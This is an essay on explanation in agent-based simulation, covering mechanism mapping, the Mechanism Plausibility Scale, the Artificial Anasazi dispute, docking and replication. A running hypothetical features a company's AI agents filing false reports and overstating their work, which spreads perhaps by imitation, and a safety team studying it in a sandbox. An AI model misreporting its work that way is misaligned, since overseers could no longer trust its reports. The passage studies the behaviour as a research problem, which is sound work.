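Brandon's continuum suggests a single path from guesswork to established fact. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, complicates this with the case of tiger bush, vegetation that grows in regular bands in dry regions such as southwest Niger. The bands appear with many kinds of plants and soils, and no variation in the ground accounts for them. Several idealised models produce such bands. Bokulich observes that scientists can usually be more confident in a broad description of a mechanism than in a detailed one. A broad account may therefore be how-actually while each detailed version is still only how-possibly. Zhao and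 colleagues take this to mean that the path branches, because each answer raises new questions about how the mechanism works in detail.

The company's investigation could branch in the same way. If blocking messages showed that the failures spread by message, the company would have a partial how-actually explanation. It would still not know whether the agents were imitating one another and, if so, whether they were responding to the label "accepted" or to the number of false reports. The company may not need to know this if it only wants to contain the failures, but it probably does if it wants to change how the agents behave.

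### Matching the parts of a model to real parts

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives an example of a device that produces the right results in the wrong way. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which together make a slide rule, can multiply numbers because

log(a × b) = log a + log b.

To multiply 2 by 3 on a slide rule, the user lays a length of log 2 (0.301) end to end with a length of log 3 (0.477) and reads off 6, the number whose logarithm is the total, 0.778. Someone who learned multiplication at school gets the same answer, but not by adding lengths, so the slide rule does not explain how people multiply.

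Multiplying on paper and using a slide rule give the same correct answers but lead to different typical mistakes, because only the paper method involves carrying. To work out 47 × 8 on paper, a pupil multiplies 8 by 7, writes down 6 and carries 5. A pupil who forgets to add the 5 gets 326 instead of 376. Someone who slightly misreads a slide rule gets something like 375 or 378.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned this idea into a general requirement in 2011, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They hold that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if the model maps plausibly onto the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities and organisation, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

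Accuracy alone does not meet this requirement. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical signal that travels along a squid's giant nerve fibre. They derived the equations partly from laws of physics and chemistry, and scientists can use them to work out many electrical features of neurons in many species. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the signal. Craver argues that they were right, because they had only a sketchy idea of the mechanism behind it, and later researchers filled in the details.

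In the research team's mapping, the planted report would stand for the first false report in the company's log, and the label "accepted" would stand for some sign of approval that the company's agents can see. The mapping would also include the claim that seeing an approved false report makes those agents more likely to write one. Writing this down gives the team specific claims to check, though it doesn't make them true. If the company's log has no labels, for instance, an important part of the sandbox has no counterpart in deployment.

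Craver also warns about filler terms, words such as "process" or "encode" that name an activity without describing it. They are harmless as long as everyone remembers that the details are missing. "Contagion" can easily become one in research on groups of agents. A team that calls false reports contagious, without saying what passes from one agent to another, has mostly restated that there are more of them.

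Lauren Ross argues against the mapping requirement in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*. Certain neurons in rats, crustaceans and humans differ greatly in their molecules but become excited in the same characteristic way. Researchers explain this by showing that detailed models of all these neurons reduce to one simple model. A model that matched the parts of any one kind of neuron would leave out what the different kinds have in common. Her objection seems good when the question is why many different systems behave alike. It has less force for a company that wants to know why its own agents filed false reports, because that question is about the parts of a particular system.

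### Knowing what would change the outcome

A model whose parts match the real ones should also let us predict what would happen if some of those parts were different. The philosopher James Woodward made this idea central to his 2003 account of explanation. On his account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if the factors behind it had been different. The account is called interventionist because it treats a factor as a cause of an outcome if intervening to change that factor, while holding other relevant factors fixed, would change the outcome.

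Craver uses this account to say why explanations are worth having even when an accurate description is already available: they let people control a system under conditions they have not met before. In Daniel Povinelli's experiments, chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube that had a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could not catch the peanut, the three still used the far end. They had apparently learned a rule that worked, but not what the trap did.

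Simulations can provide this kind of knowledge, but only if the modeller does more than generate the pattern. Marchionni and Ylikoski divide simulation work into a generative component and an experimental one. In the generative component, the modeller sets the rules, runs the program and obtains the pattern, which proves that the mechanism can produce it in principle. In the experimental component, the modeller systematically changes the assumptions to see how the pattern depends on them.

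Marchionni and Ylikoski's example of a model with almost no experimental component is Alan Kirman and Nicolaas Vriend's simulation of the Marseille fish market. Buyers at the real market were very loyal to particular sellers, and prices for fish differed persistently, although the same people met in the same place every day. In the simulation, buyers chose which sellers to visit and which prices to accept. Sellers chose how much to supply, what to charge and whether to treat loyal customers differently. All of them learned from what had paid off before, and both loyalty and price differences appeared. Kirman and Vriend concluded that the model explained both facts. Marchionni and Ylikoski think this claim is overstated, because Kirman and Vriend varied only how much the buyers differed from one another. The simulation therefore showed that the assumptions were enough to produce the pattern,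 but showed little about how they did so or which of them mattered. Marchionni and Ylikoski endorse Michael Macy and Andreas Flache's revision of Epstein's motto: "If you don't know how you grew it, you didn't explain it."

Modellers make some changes to a simulation only to check that an unrealistic assumption is harmless. For example, a modeller might replace a flat grid with one whose opposite edges join up. Neither grid looks much like a city, but if the result stays the same, the grid's shape probably does not matter. To identify a factor that explains the outcome, the modeller must show that varying it within a realistic range changes the outcome.

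By this standard, Vaid's experiments on cheating do more than generate a failure, since they show how copying changes when there is an audit or a warning. But these results are about the sandbox, and they carry over to the company's system only if the parts of the two correspond. The team therefore needs the experiments to test its hypothesis in simulation, and the mapping between the parts to know whether the results apply outside the sandbox.

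### The Mechanism Plausibility Scale

Zhao and colleagues have turned these ideas into a scale for agent-based models, with simulations that use language models particularly in mind. They describe a model as a set of four components:

M = (S, T, I, E).

S is the simulation, including its agents, environment and rules. T is the target phenomenon, defined precisely enough to check whether the simulation produced it. I is the modeller's intent, which contains a hypothesis about the mechanism and a mapping from the simulation to the real system. E is evidence for any of the other components. A model's level on the scale depends on how many of these components it has, and modellers must add them in this order. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the levels with a hypothetical simulation of a social media platform.

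At Level 0, a simulation has no target phenomenon. Researchers let language-model agents post, reply and share freely to try out a new technique, and they watch what happens. Since a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, such a simulation can't represent a mechanism.

At Level 1 the researchers define polarisation as a certain clustering of sentiment scores over time and adjust the simulation until that clustering appears. Human raters may also find the agents' conversations believable, which is the main test in most studies of this kind. The simulation shows that polarisation can arise among such agents, and it may help forecast polarisation on platforms with similar features. But the cause could be the agents' prompts, the shape of the network, the recommendation algorithm, or some combination. The researchers may even have written prompts that more or less force the agents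 to polarise. Such prompts are acceptable at Level 1 but would undermine any claim to have explained polarisation.

The researchers reach Level 2 when they state a hypothesis and a mapping. They propose that agents respond to posts that fit their initial views, and that the recommendation algorithm amplifies this by showing everyone the posts that get the most responses. The agents stand for real users, and the simulated feed for the real one. The researchers can now meaningfully ask what would happen without the algorithm, and the answer could count against the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues place Schelling's model at this level. They also note that two modellers could propose different mappings for the same simulation and target, so a mapping needs its own justification. A modeller who uses an agent with a described persona to stand for a person of that kind assumes that the language model's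 training data contained the right information about how such people behave.

At Level 3 the researchers add evidence by setting the agents' initial views from a survey of political attitudes in a particular region and copying the ranking method of a documented platform. They also weaken the algorithm's amplification in the simulation and find that polarisation falls, in line with earlier empirical studies. From this level on, the scale is a gradient, and a model becomes more plausible as its evidence improves. Level Ω lies beyond this gradient, and a model there would describe every mechanism behind the phenomenon and leave no doubt that it was correct. Nobody can reach this level, partly because every test checks many assumptions at once, so a failure does not show which one was wrong.

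Zhao and colleagues do not regard models at the lower levels as worse, since a model can be useful without explaining anything. The scale mainly helps modellers avoid claiming more than their work supports. One error it exposes is treating evidence about single agents as evidence about the group. In one simulation of fake news, the evidence was that a language-model agent could share news in line with its assigned personality. This does not show that the simulated network spreads fake news as a real one does. A safety team would make the same mistake if it showed that one agent overstates its work and concluded that it understood how overstatement spreads through a group.

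### What Level 3 leaves open

Level 3 is the weakest part of the scale. Zhao and colleagues write that adding any evidence is enough to reach it, although they also ask whether the evidence bears on the hypothesis and could in principle count against it. They tested early versions of the scale by having two reviewers independently rate 15 papers on simulations with language models. The reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a weighted kappa of 0.207 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When the reviewers rated the agents and the whole simulation separately in a second round, kappa rose to 0.503 for the agents but only to 0.255 for the simulations.

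After the reviewers discussed their differences, nine of the 15 simulations were rated Level 3. Two of the nine were simulations of fake news that Zhao and colleagues had themselves criticised for confusing agents with groups. They concluded that their definition of evidence was too broad and turned the scale into a checklist.

The checklist still has a gap, because evidence can bear on a hypothesis, and even be capable of refuting it, without favouring it over a rival. Suppose the company's false reports began in the same week as a software update that gave agents access to the shared log and also changed the wording of their instructions. Before looking at the dates, the research team thought imitation 40% likely, the new wording 40% likely, and some other cause 20% likely. It would expect this timing with a probability of 0.9 if either imitation or the wording was the cause, and 0.1 otherwise.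 By Bayes' rule, the probability of imitation is now

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.36/0.74,

or about 49%. The evidence was a real test, because if the reports had begun at some other time, the probability of imitation would have dropped to about 15%. But the new wording has also risen to 49%, so the team is no closer to choosing between them. In Brandon's terms, both explanations have moved along the continuum together.

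Zhao and colleagues rate Artificial Anasazi at Level 3, citing evidence such as tree rings, soil analysis and studies of how much food Puebloan households needed. This evidence makes the model's inputs more realistic, but rival accounts of why the farmers left the valley could use the same inputs. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has disputed that the model explains the farmers' departure. The survey data in the polarisation example have the same limitation, because they would fit just as well if users became polarised by unfollowing people they disagreed with and the feed had little effect.

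Brandon's list for adaptations is stricter, because a biologist with plenty of evidence that a trait is inherited still needs evidence that selection acted on it. Modellers could make Level 3 stricter too, by naming at least one rival mechanism and an observation that would distinguish it from their own. The social media researchers, for example, could ask a platform to switch off its ranking algorithm for a random sample of real communities. Those communities should become less polarised than the others if the algorithm is amplifying polarisation, but switching it off should make little difference if unfollowing is responsible.

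## The Artificial Anasazi dispute

Researchers can now check much of Grüne-Yanoff's objection to Artificial Anasazi, because the model's builders fitted it to the record of a real place, and others have since rebuilt the model and searched for alternative rules.

### The valley and its simulated households

The Ancestral Puebloans, whom archaeologists have often called the Anasazi, farmed Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona until about AD 1300 and then left. Tree rings, pollen and sediments preserve a detailed record of the climate and groundwater of the valley, which covers only 96 square kilometres. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, by Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, uses this record to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced in each year from 400 to 1400. It relates drought to maize yields using crop statistics from southwestern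 Colorado. An archaeological survey provides rough estimates of how many households lived in the valley at each date, and where.

Each agent in the model is a household of five people. A person eats 160 kg of maize a year, so a household needs 800 kg, and it can store up to two years' supply. Every year the household adds its stored grain to the harvest it expects based on last year's. If the total won't last another year, it takes the free plot nearest its home that should yield at least 800 kg. It then settles close to the new plot, if possible on poorer land and near water. A household that finds no plot leaves the valley. Households also split when a daughter marries, and they end at a maximum age. The rules contain no religion, politics or violence, and Axtell and colleagues call their account strictly environmental.

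An earlier version had produced a population curve with the right general shape but far too many people. When the modellers changed the households' settings to reduce the population, it died out too early. They therefore let households differ in their maximum age, their fertile years and how often they split, drawing each value at random from a range. The endpoints of the three ranges were six adjustable numbers, and two more controlled the average harvest and how much harvests varied. The modellers then searched for the eight values that brought the simulated number of households closest to the archaeological estimate. They measured closeness by the sum of the yearly differences, by the sum of their squares, which gave large misses more weight, and by the largest single difference.

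The best runs follow the estimated population closely, though they are too low for the first 200 years and somewhat too high at the peak just after 1100. The simulated settlements cluster along the boundaries between the valley's zones and shift northward over time, as the real ones did. But in the simulation a smaller population remains in the north after 1300, when nobody lived in the real valley.

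Axtell and colleagues concluded that something other than the environment had pushed or pulled the last inhabitants out. They suggest that hunger and disease may have combined to kill more people than the model allows, or that the remaining population was too small to maintain its institutions. They still hold that their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history", because they define explaining a history as specifying agents that generate it. This definition omits Epstein's proviso that a model that generates a history is only a candidate explanation of it.

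### Why a good fit might explain nothing

Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A causal explanation has to rest on causal regularities that are true, or at least well confirmed. In this model, the regularities are the households' rules.
2. The model's fit does not confirm the rules, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well.
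3. Independent evidence for the rules is not available.
4. The model therefore describes at most one possible causal history among a very large number.
5. A very large number of possible histories brings us hardly any closer to the actual one.

Grüne-Yanoff illustrates the first premise with simulations of car crashes. Engineers divide a car into small cells, measure the material in each one, and use the equations of motion to compute how the force of an impact travels from cell to cell. Such a simulation can explain why a windscreen broke, because the engineers measured the car and physicists had already confirmed the equations. The Anasazi modellers had good measurements of the land, but nothing as well confirmed as the equations of motion to describe how the people on it behaved.

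The third premise needs the most argument. Nobody can observe how the households chose their land, and they left no written record of it, so the modellers relied on ethnographies of later Pueblo groups and other subsistence farmers. But small-scale farming societies differ widely in how far people share food and help one another, which could well affect who starves or leaves in a bad year. Experiments with living people would raise the same doubt. They would also test behaviour only under particular conditions, whereas the model applies the same rules from the settling of an empty valley through crowding and slow decline to the final collapse. Farmers who look for another free plot when land is plentiful might fight over plots when it is scarce.

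Experimenters could in principle test people under all these conditions. Grüne-Yanoff replies that the experiments would then have taught them everything of interest, and they would no longer need the simulation. This seems wrong. Schelling wrote the rule his counters followed and still had to move them to see what happened. Similarly, an experimenter could find out how a farmer responds to a failed harvest or a crowded valley without learning what a valley of such farmers would do over five centuries.

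In support of the fifth premise, Grüne-Yanoff allows that finding two or three possible histories would be real progress, since evidence might show which one occurred. With thousands of possible histories, nearly all the work of finding the actual one remains. Grüne-Yanoff therefore looks for ways to shorten the list without new evidence. One comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who observed that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. If someone asks why you shouted rather than whistled, you can leave out every cause that would have been the same in both cases. Grüne-Yanoff thinks this can't help here because the modellers asked how the whole history came about, without contrasting it with an alternative.

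In the model, some people remain in the valley after 1300, although everyone actually left. If the model gets the harvests about right, the valley could have fed some people, so poor harvests alone don't explain why everyone left rather than only most of them. The model's failure to empty the valley is therefore probably more informative than its success with the earlier centuries.

### Possible functional analysis

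Grüne-Yanoff thinks such simulations still have some use because they may offer a possible functional analysis, an idea that builds on work by the philosopher Robert Cummins. A functional analysis explains a system's ability to do something by breaking it down into simpler abilities of the system's parts and showing how those parts are organised. It is only a possible analysis if nobody has shown that the real system works this way.

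One example is an early simulation of the atmosphere. It started from six well-accepted equations and produced realistic winds and pressures for about four simulated weeks before the patterns became chaotic. Attempts to correct the errors failed. The modellers then assumed that the atmosphere keeps all its kinetic energy, although they knew that friction turns some of it into heat, and the simulation became stable. The false assumption can't be a cause of the real weather, but because it damped the instabilities, the modellers learned that one or more things in the real atmosphere must do the same.

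In the valley, the population's ability to disperse in a drought breaks down into each household's ability to look for land and move. Grüne-Yanoff says the dispersal consists of the households' moves, so they do not cause it. But the published model also fails as a functional analysis. It does not reproduce the abandonment, and its builders mention push and pull factors but never added any to the program.

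The modelers also couldn't have added just any rule. Cummins holds that an analysis is more interesting if the parts do something simpler than the whole and different in kind. A rule that makes each emigrant draw a growing number of others along would empty the valley, but it would mostly restate that people left en masse.

Grüne-Yanoff uses Cummins's criteria to pick the best of many possible analyses. The criteria identify the analysis that would explain the most if it were right, but a false analysis can be as simple as a true one. We would still need evidence to find out what emptied the valley.

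### Elsenbroich's reply

Corinna Elsenbroich, who defends agent-based modelling, replies that this standard would leave the social sciences without any causal explanations. Social scientists rarely have complete data on individuals, they usually can't test each factor in isolation, and some rival account nearly always fits the evidence equally well. Grüne-Yanoff's objection therefore applies to social science in general, not just to simulation.

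Elsenbroich also rejects the choice between a full causal history and a mere functional analysis. A mechanistic explanation can be incomplete on the account of mechanisms that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published in 2000. Schelling's model leaves out most of what separates people in real cities, but Elsenbroich thinks it still shows how one cause can work. A functional analysis becomes almost the same as a mechanistic explanation if we take its parts to be real things with real causal powers, so it doesn't need a separate, lesser category. Elsenbroich considers the comparison with the atmosphere unfair because the atmospheric modellers put in something they knew to be false, whereas the Anasazi modellers only left things out.

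The last objection is a good one. The argument about incomplete explanations also works against anyone who demands a full causal history, and Grüne-Yanoff does write of "full" explanations. But the first premise requires well-confirmed rules, which is a different demand. Mackie's fire experts left out a great deal when they blamed the short-circuit, but they still needed evidence that it had occurred. Similarly, a partial explanation of the valley's history needs evidence that households chose land as the model describes.

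The premise doesn't rule out social science in general either. Someone investigating an industrial accident can interview the supervisors and read the maintenance records, and a company can read what its agents wrote. The premise is hardest for archaeologists to satisfy, because the people they study are dead and often left no writing. Elsenbroich's reply doesn't seem to refute the premise, as long as the premise covers only the causes that an explanation names.

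### Where the fit comes from

In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) examined which parts of the model produced the fit, a question nobody in this exchange had asked. He rebuilt the program and compared it with a much simpler calculation that contains no households. The calculation assumes that the population each year equals the valley's carrying capacity, measured as the number of hectares that could each feed one household. The model's match to the archaeological record depended on two settings that adjust this capacity. The households' behaviour made only "a modest improvement" over the simpler calculation.

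The two settings are the harvest adjustment, which multiplies every yield, and the harvest variance, which controls how much harvests differ. They matter so much because a plot must reach a fixed yield to feed a household. *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* lists an unadjusted yield of 821 kg per hectare for the northern and middle parts of the valley in an ordinary year, just over the 800 kg that a household needs. Suppose that soil quality is normally distributed across plots, with a mean of 1 and the harvest variance as its standard deviation. At the original settings, an adjustment of 1 and a variance of 0.1, a plot needs a quality of at least 800/821, or 0.97, to feed a household, and about 60% of plots qualify. At Janssen's best settings, 0.56 and 0.4, the average plot yields only 460 kg, so a plot needs a quality of 1.74, and about 3% qualify. With the same lower yields but a variance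 of 0.1, practically no plot could feed a household in an ordinary year.

Tuning the two settings can raise or lower the whole population curve and change the size of its swings, but it can't change which years were dry, because that comes from the tree rings and sediments. The match in timing is therefore fair evidence that harvests limited the population. It is very weak evidence of how households chose their plots, since the simple count matches the record almost as well without simulating any households.

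Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky later used evolutionary computing to search a wider set of parameters. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* (Gunaratne and Garibay, 2020) gives ranges of 5% either side of the values this search found. The last column of the table shows the midpoints of those ranges.

| Setting | Original | Axtell and colleagues | Janssen | Stonedahl and Wilensky |
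|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest adjustment | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Harvest variance | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Maize needed per person (kg a year) | 160 | 160 | 160 | 185 |
| Maximum age of a household (years) | 30 | 30–36 | 38 | 40–50 |
| Yearly probability of splitting | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.17–0.20 |

In Stonedahl and Wilensky's version of the model, people eat about 16% more maize than in Janssen's (185 kg a year instead of 160), but the harvest adjustment is about 14% higher, so the two changes nearly cancel. Households also last longer and split more often. Because different parameter values can produce similar results (equifinality), the population record can't show which amount of maize people needed.

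The table also counts against a claim by Axtell and colleagues that differences between the agents were crucial to the close fit. Their best settings for the average of 15 runs gave every household the same probability of splitting. Janssen also gave every household the same maximum age and the same age at which fertility ends, and still reproduced the record. Variation in the harvests seems to have mattered instead.

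A harvest adjustment of about 0.6 isn't absurd. Axtell and colleagues assumed that households could use only 64% of the potential yield, because they left some land fallow, lost some maize to rodents, insects and mildew, and kept some as seed. But the searches selected these values because they fitted the population record, so the fit is not evidence that harvests were that low.

### Twenty other ways to choose a farm

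The second premise, that many other rules would fit equally well, had less support in 2009 than Grüne-Yanoff thought. Grüne-Yanoff cites Axtell and colleagues for similar results from a version with individuals in place of households, but they had only said they envisioned one. Some of the model's builders later made such a version, Artificial Long House Valley. According to CoMSES Net, an online library of models, individuals in it are born and die, while households still choose the land. Its early runs did not fit at all, and in most of them the population grew exponentially and then crashed.

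Gunaratne and Garibay gave much better support. They kept the rest of the original model and evolved the rule households use to choose their next plot, using a kind of search Epstein calls inverse generative social science. A rule could combine nine factors, including distance, soil quality, last year's yield, the presence of other households and whether the plot was in a different zone. Households could know about every plot in the valley, or only about those known to their family, their neighbours or the most successful farmers. They ran the search 20 times, each with 100 generations of 50 rules.

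The lowest error anyone had reached by tuning parameters under the original nearest-plot rule was 733.6. In 15 of the 20 runs, the search found a rule with a lower error, but the winning rules differed widely. In four runs the best rule was simply to move to another zone. In two it was to take the best soil, and in two more it was to take the farthest plot, the opposite of the original rule. (One passage of the paper defines the distance score the other way round, but the formulas and discussion both treat a higher score as farther away.) A rule with six factors had the lowest error, 687.

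The highest error among the 20 winners was 755. Gunaratne and Garibay call these figures root mean squared errors, but they are probably square roots of summed squares, because a typical error of 700 households would be implausible in such a small valley. If so, the best rule missed by about 29 households in a typical year of the 550-year period, and the worst by about 32. Some of that difference is luck, since the rule of moving to another zone had an error of 715 in one run and 753 in another.

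The population record can still provide evidence against a rule. Gunaratne and Garibay built three new rules from the factors that seemed most important and ran each 100 times with slightly varied settings. All three fit the record significantly better than the nearest-plot rule, even though the settings came from a search that used the nearest-plot rule. They conclude that this falsifies the assumption that closeness alone governed the choice of farm. They also cite archaeological evidence that communities in the wider region were organised and hierarchical, which makes it more likely that social considerations played a part.

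"Falsified" is too strong, because the nearest-plot rule might fit just as well after some other change to the program. All the candidates also assume that every household followed the same rule. Still, the result improves on the second premise, because fit can make some rules less plausible, although many very different ones remain plausible here.

### An embarrassment or riches

Grüne-Yanoff calls the ability of agent-based models to generate so many candidate explanations "not an asset, but an embarrassment". Epstein replies in *Inverse Generative Social Science* that it is "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment", since new evidence can decide between the candidates. The underlying disagreement is whether such evidence can be obtained.

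Epstein compares the situation to hurricane forecasting, where several models together give a cone of possible tracks. This comparison suits prediction better than explanation. If the cone covers a town, residents have good reason to leave whichever model is right. But a historian learns little about how families chose their land by averaging a "nearest plot" rule and a "farthest plot" rule.

The number of candidate histories matters less than Grüne-Yanoff suggests. Suppose a thousand candidates all made harvests the limit on population and differed only in how households chose their plots. They could not show how households chose plots, but the claim about harvests would not depend on which candidate was true. The Anasazi candidates do agree about harvests in this way, but they all run inside the same program, where households live on maize and only hunger and age remove them. To test the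 claim about harvests, modellers would have to include candidates in which something else, such as violence or disease, could limit the population.

Settlement locations are probably the best evidence of how households chose plots. Dean, Epstein and colleagues describe an archaeological survey that covered the whole valley. Gunaratne and Garibay fitted their rules to the number of households and did not test where the simulated households lived. Someone could run their 20 winning rules with the same settings and compare the predicted settlements with the surveyed sites, period by period. New sites should mostly appear close to old ones if households took the nearest plot, but across the valley within a generation if they moved to another zone. The original model already reproduces the shift to the north, so its rivals would have to reproduce it too. If several rules put people in the same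 places, this comparison could not distinguish between them.

A map of the valley can't show why people abandoned it, because different causes would leave it looking much the same. Some of the evidence would have to come from the places where people went. If disease killed most of the last inhabitants, few of them arrived anywhere else. If they moved away together, settlements elsewhere should have gained newcomers at about that time. The dates of the last buildings in the valley would also help. If hunger drove families out, they should have left one by one, starting with those on the worst land. If they decided collectively to leave, building should have stopped everywhere within a few years, even beside fields that could still feed a household.

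Archaeologists have assembled this kind of evidence for Central Mesa Verde, another part of the region, where the population grew from a few thousand settlers to about 26,000 by 1260. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* draws on a long project there that combines excavation records, reconstructed climate and agent-based models. If similar evidence for Long House Valley distinguished between the rival accounts, the many candidate explanations would have been useful for showing archaeologists what to look for. If it did not, Grüne-Yanoff would be right about this valley, even if Epstein is right about simulation in general.

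## Docking: comparing one simulation with another

Janssen found out where Artificial Anasazi's fit came from by rebuilding the program and comparing it with a simpler calculation. Modellers can also use docking, in which they take two simulations that different people wrote for different purposes, adjust both to the same conditions, and test whether the results are equivalent. If the results agree, a programming mistake or an incidental choice is less likely to have produced them, but both models may still be wrong about the target system.

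### Axelrod's villages in Sugarscape

In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) took the term "docking" from the docking of dissimilar spacecraft in orbit. They had two models in which culture spreads between neighbours. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had built a small one to study a single rule, and Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein, who also worked on Artificial Anasazi, had built a much larger one called Sugarscape.

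In Axelrod's model, every square of a grid holds an agent, which one can think of as a village. A village has several features, such as its style of dress or its religious practices, and each feature takes one of several values. At each step the program picks a village at random, then one of its four neighbours, then a feature. If the two villages match on that feature, the first copies the neighbour's value for another feature on which they differ. Otherwise nothing happens. Similar villages therefore tend to become more alike, while villages with nothing in common never influence each other. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

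Axelrod wanted to know whether this rule could keep a society divided into several cultures, and found that it could if villages had few features and many possible values for each. Surprisingly, the number of separate cultural regions rose and then fell as the grid grew.

Sugarscape's agents roam a landscape in search of sugar, and they can trade, fight, reproduce and catch diseases. Their cultural rule differs from Axelrod's in that the active agent changes a feature of each neighbour to match its own, however little they have in common. To dock the models, Axtell and Epstein fixed the agents in place, put one on every square, limited their vision to the four nearest squares and gave the landscape edges. They also replaced Sugarscape's cultural rule with Axelrod's.

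They worked from a draft of Axelrod's article and deliberately did not use his code, but they needed a meeting to clear up ambiguities. Two months later Axtell noticed another difference. In Axelrod's model the active agent changed itself, whereas in Sugarscape it still changed its neighbour. Squares at the edge have fewer neighbours, so their chances of changing differed between the two versions. The whole exercise took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37.

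By then Sugarscape had largely become a second version of Axelrod's model. The comparison could therefore show whether Axelrod's results depended on his particular program, but not whether a different mechanism would also produce them.

### Three standards of equivalence

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards for calling two models equivalent:

- Numerical identity means that both models produce exactly the same numbers. Nobody expects this of models that use random numbers.
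- Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests can't tell the two models' distributions of results apart.
- Relational equivalence means that the results show the same pattern, for example that the number of cultures falls in both models as the number of features rises.

They aimed for distributional equivalence and made twelve comparisons. Nine used different combinations of features and values on a 10 by 10 grid, with ten runs of each model. The other three used different grid sizes, with 40 runs. Eleven of the twelve showed no significant difference. With five features and 15 values, for instance, Axelrod's model averaged 20.0 regions and Sugarscape 21.3.

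The exception was the 20 by 20 grid, where Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape only 9.23. Relational equivalence still held, because both models had fewer regions on this grid than on the 10 by 10 one. The cause of the gap was the order in which agents acted. Sugarscape worked through a shuffled list, so every agent acted once before any acted twice. Axelrod's program drew an agent afresh each time, so one might act several times while another waited. The modellers had noticed this difference but thought it too small to matter. When Axtell switched Sugarscape to fresh draws, its average rose to 14.8 and all twelve comparisons passed.

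Passing these tests is only weak evidence that the models are equivalent. Each test assumed that the two distributions were the same and counted as a success if the data failed to refute that assumption. Axtell and colleagues point out that fewer runs make the assumption harder to refute, so a modeller who wants to show equivalence is more likely to succeed by running the models less.

One of their own comparisons shows the problem. With five features and ten values, Axelrod's model averaged 3.2 regions (standard deviation 1.8) and Sugarscape 5.3 (standard deviation 3.9). The standard error of the difference over ten runs each is

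√((1.8² + 3.9²)/10) ≈ 1.36,

so the gap of 2.1 is only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If 40 runs each had given the same averages and spreads, the gap would have been about 3.1 standard errors and the comparison would probably have failed.

Axtell and colleagues suggest reversing the test. The modeller would assume that the models differ by more than some percentage, and would claim equivalence only if the data refuted that assumption. Someone has to choose a percentage that suits the purpose, and showing equivalence this way would take many more runs.

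Docking also let the researchers change one thing at a time. When they allowed 100 agents to move around Sugarscape again, still using Axelrod's rule, the average number of cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1. When they paired agents at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended with a single culture. The diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depends on keeping completely different agents from influencing each other. This result is probably more useful than the eleven matches, because it suggests something to check in real societies. If villages stay different even though their people travel and mix, Axelrod's rule can't be the whole reason.

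### Assumptions that a second program exposed

Modellers more often rebuild a single model from its published description, and the rebuilt version often behaves differently. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt a model of cooperation by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod. Each of the model's 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. An agent meets others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation costs the donor 0.1 and gives the recipient 1. At the end of each generation, the program compares every agent with another chosen at random and gives the higher scorer an offspring. Riolo and colleagues found frequent donation and concluded that helping agents with similar enough tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity.

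Edmonds and Hales built two new versions independently. The table gives the percentage of meetings that led to a donation, by the number of chances to donate each agent had per generation.

| Version | 1 chance | 2 chances | 3 chances | 6 chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.1 | 4.3 | 73.6 | 78.7 |
| First rebuild | 5.1 | 42.6 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Second rebuild | 5.2 | 42.6 | 73.3 | 78.6 |
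| Ties go to the agent whose turn it is | 2.1 | 4.4 | 73.7 | 78.6 |
| Donation only if tags differ by less than the tolerance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Slight noise in inherited tags | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 |

The rebuilds matched the published figures almost exactly with three or more chances, but produced ten times the published amount of donation with two. The published description did not specify how to choose between two agents with the same score. Both rebuilds chose at random, but the results matched the original only when the tie went to the agent whose turn it was.

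The last two rows undermine the original conclusion. In the published model, agents with identical tags always donate to each other, because a difference of zero is never more than the tolerance. If the rule requires the difference to be less than the tolerance, agents with zero tolerance can refuse, and donation disappears. It also nearly disappears if offspring inherit their parent's tag with slight noise, even though the tags remain very similar. So the cooperation came from exact copies that had to donate to one another, and tolerance of similar agents contributed little. Edmonds and Hales restated the result in this narrower form.

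*Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) describes a replication of Axelrod and Hammond's model of ethnocentrism that took several corrections. In the original, about 76% of agents ended up helping only neighbours of their own colour. Wilensky's version gave 69%. A student of Axelrod's had checked that version using a variable that counted altruistic agents, thinking that it counted acts of cooperation. Correcting this made the match slightly worse. Wilensky and Rand then found that their agents reproduced before interacting, so newcomers could not benefit from help before reproducing. Their program also let agents reproduce in the same order every time, so some always had first claim on the empty squares. Fixing both problems raised the figure to 75%. A difference in how neighbours played the game had no effect, although it had looked much more serious.

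Wilensky and Rand had chosen three measures in advance, and one of them, the share of cooperative acts, still differed significantly (77% against 74%). They set this difference aside because the original claim was about ethnocentrism. That is reasonable for relational equivalence, but they had aimed for distributional equivalence and did not quite reach it.

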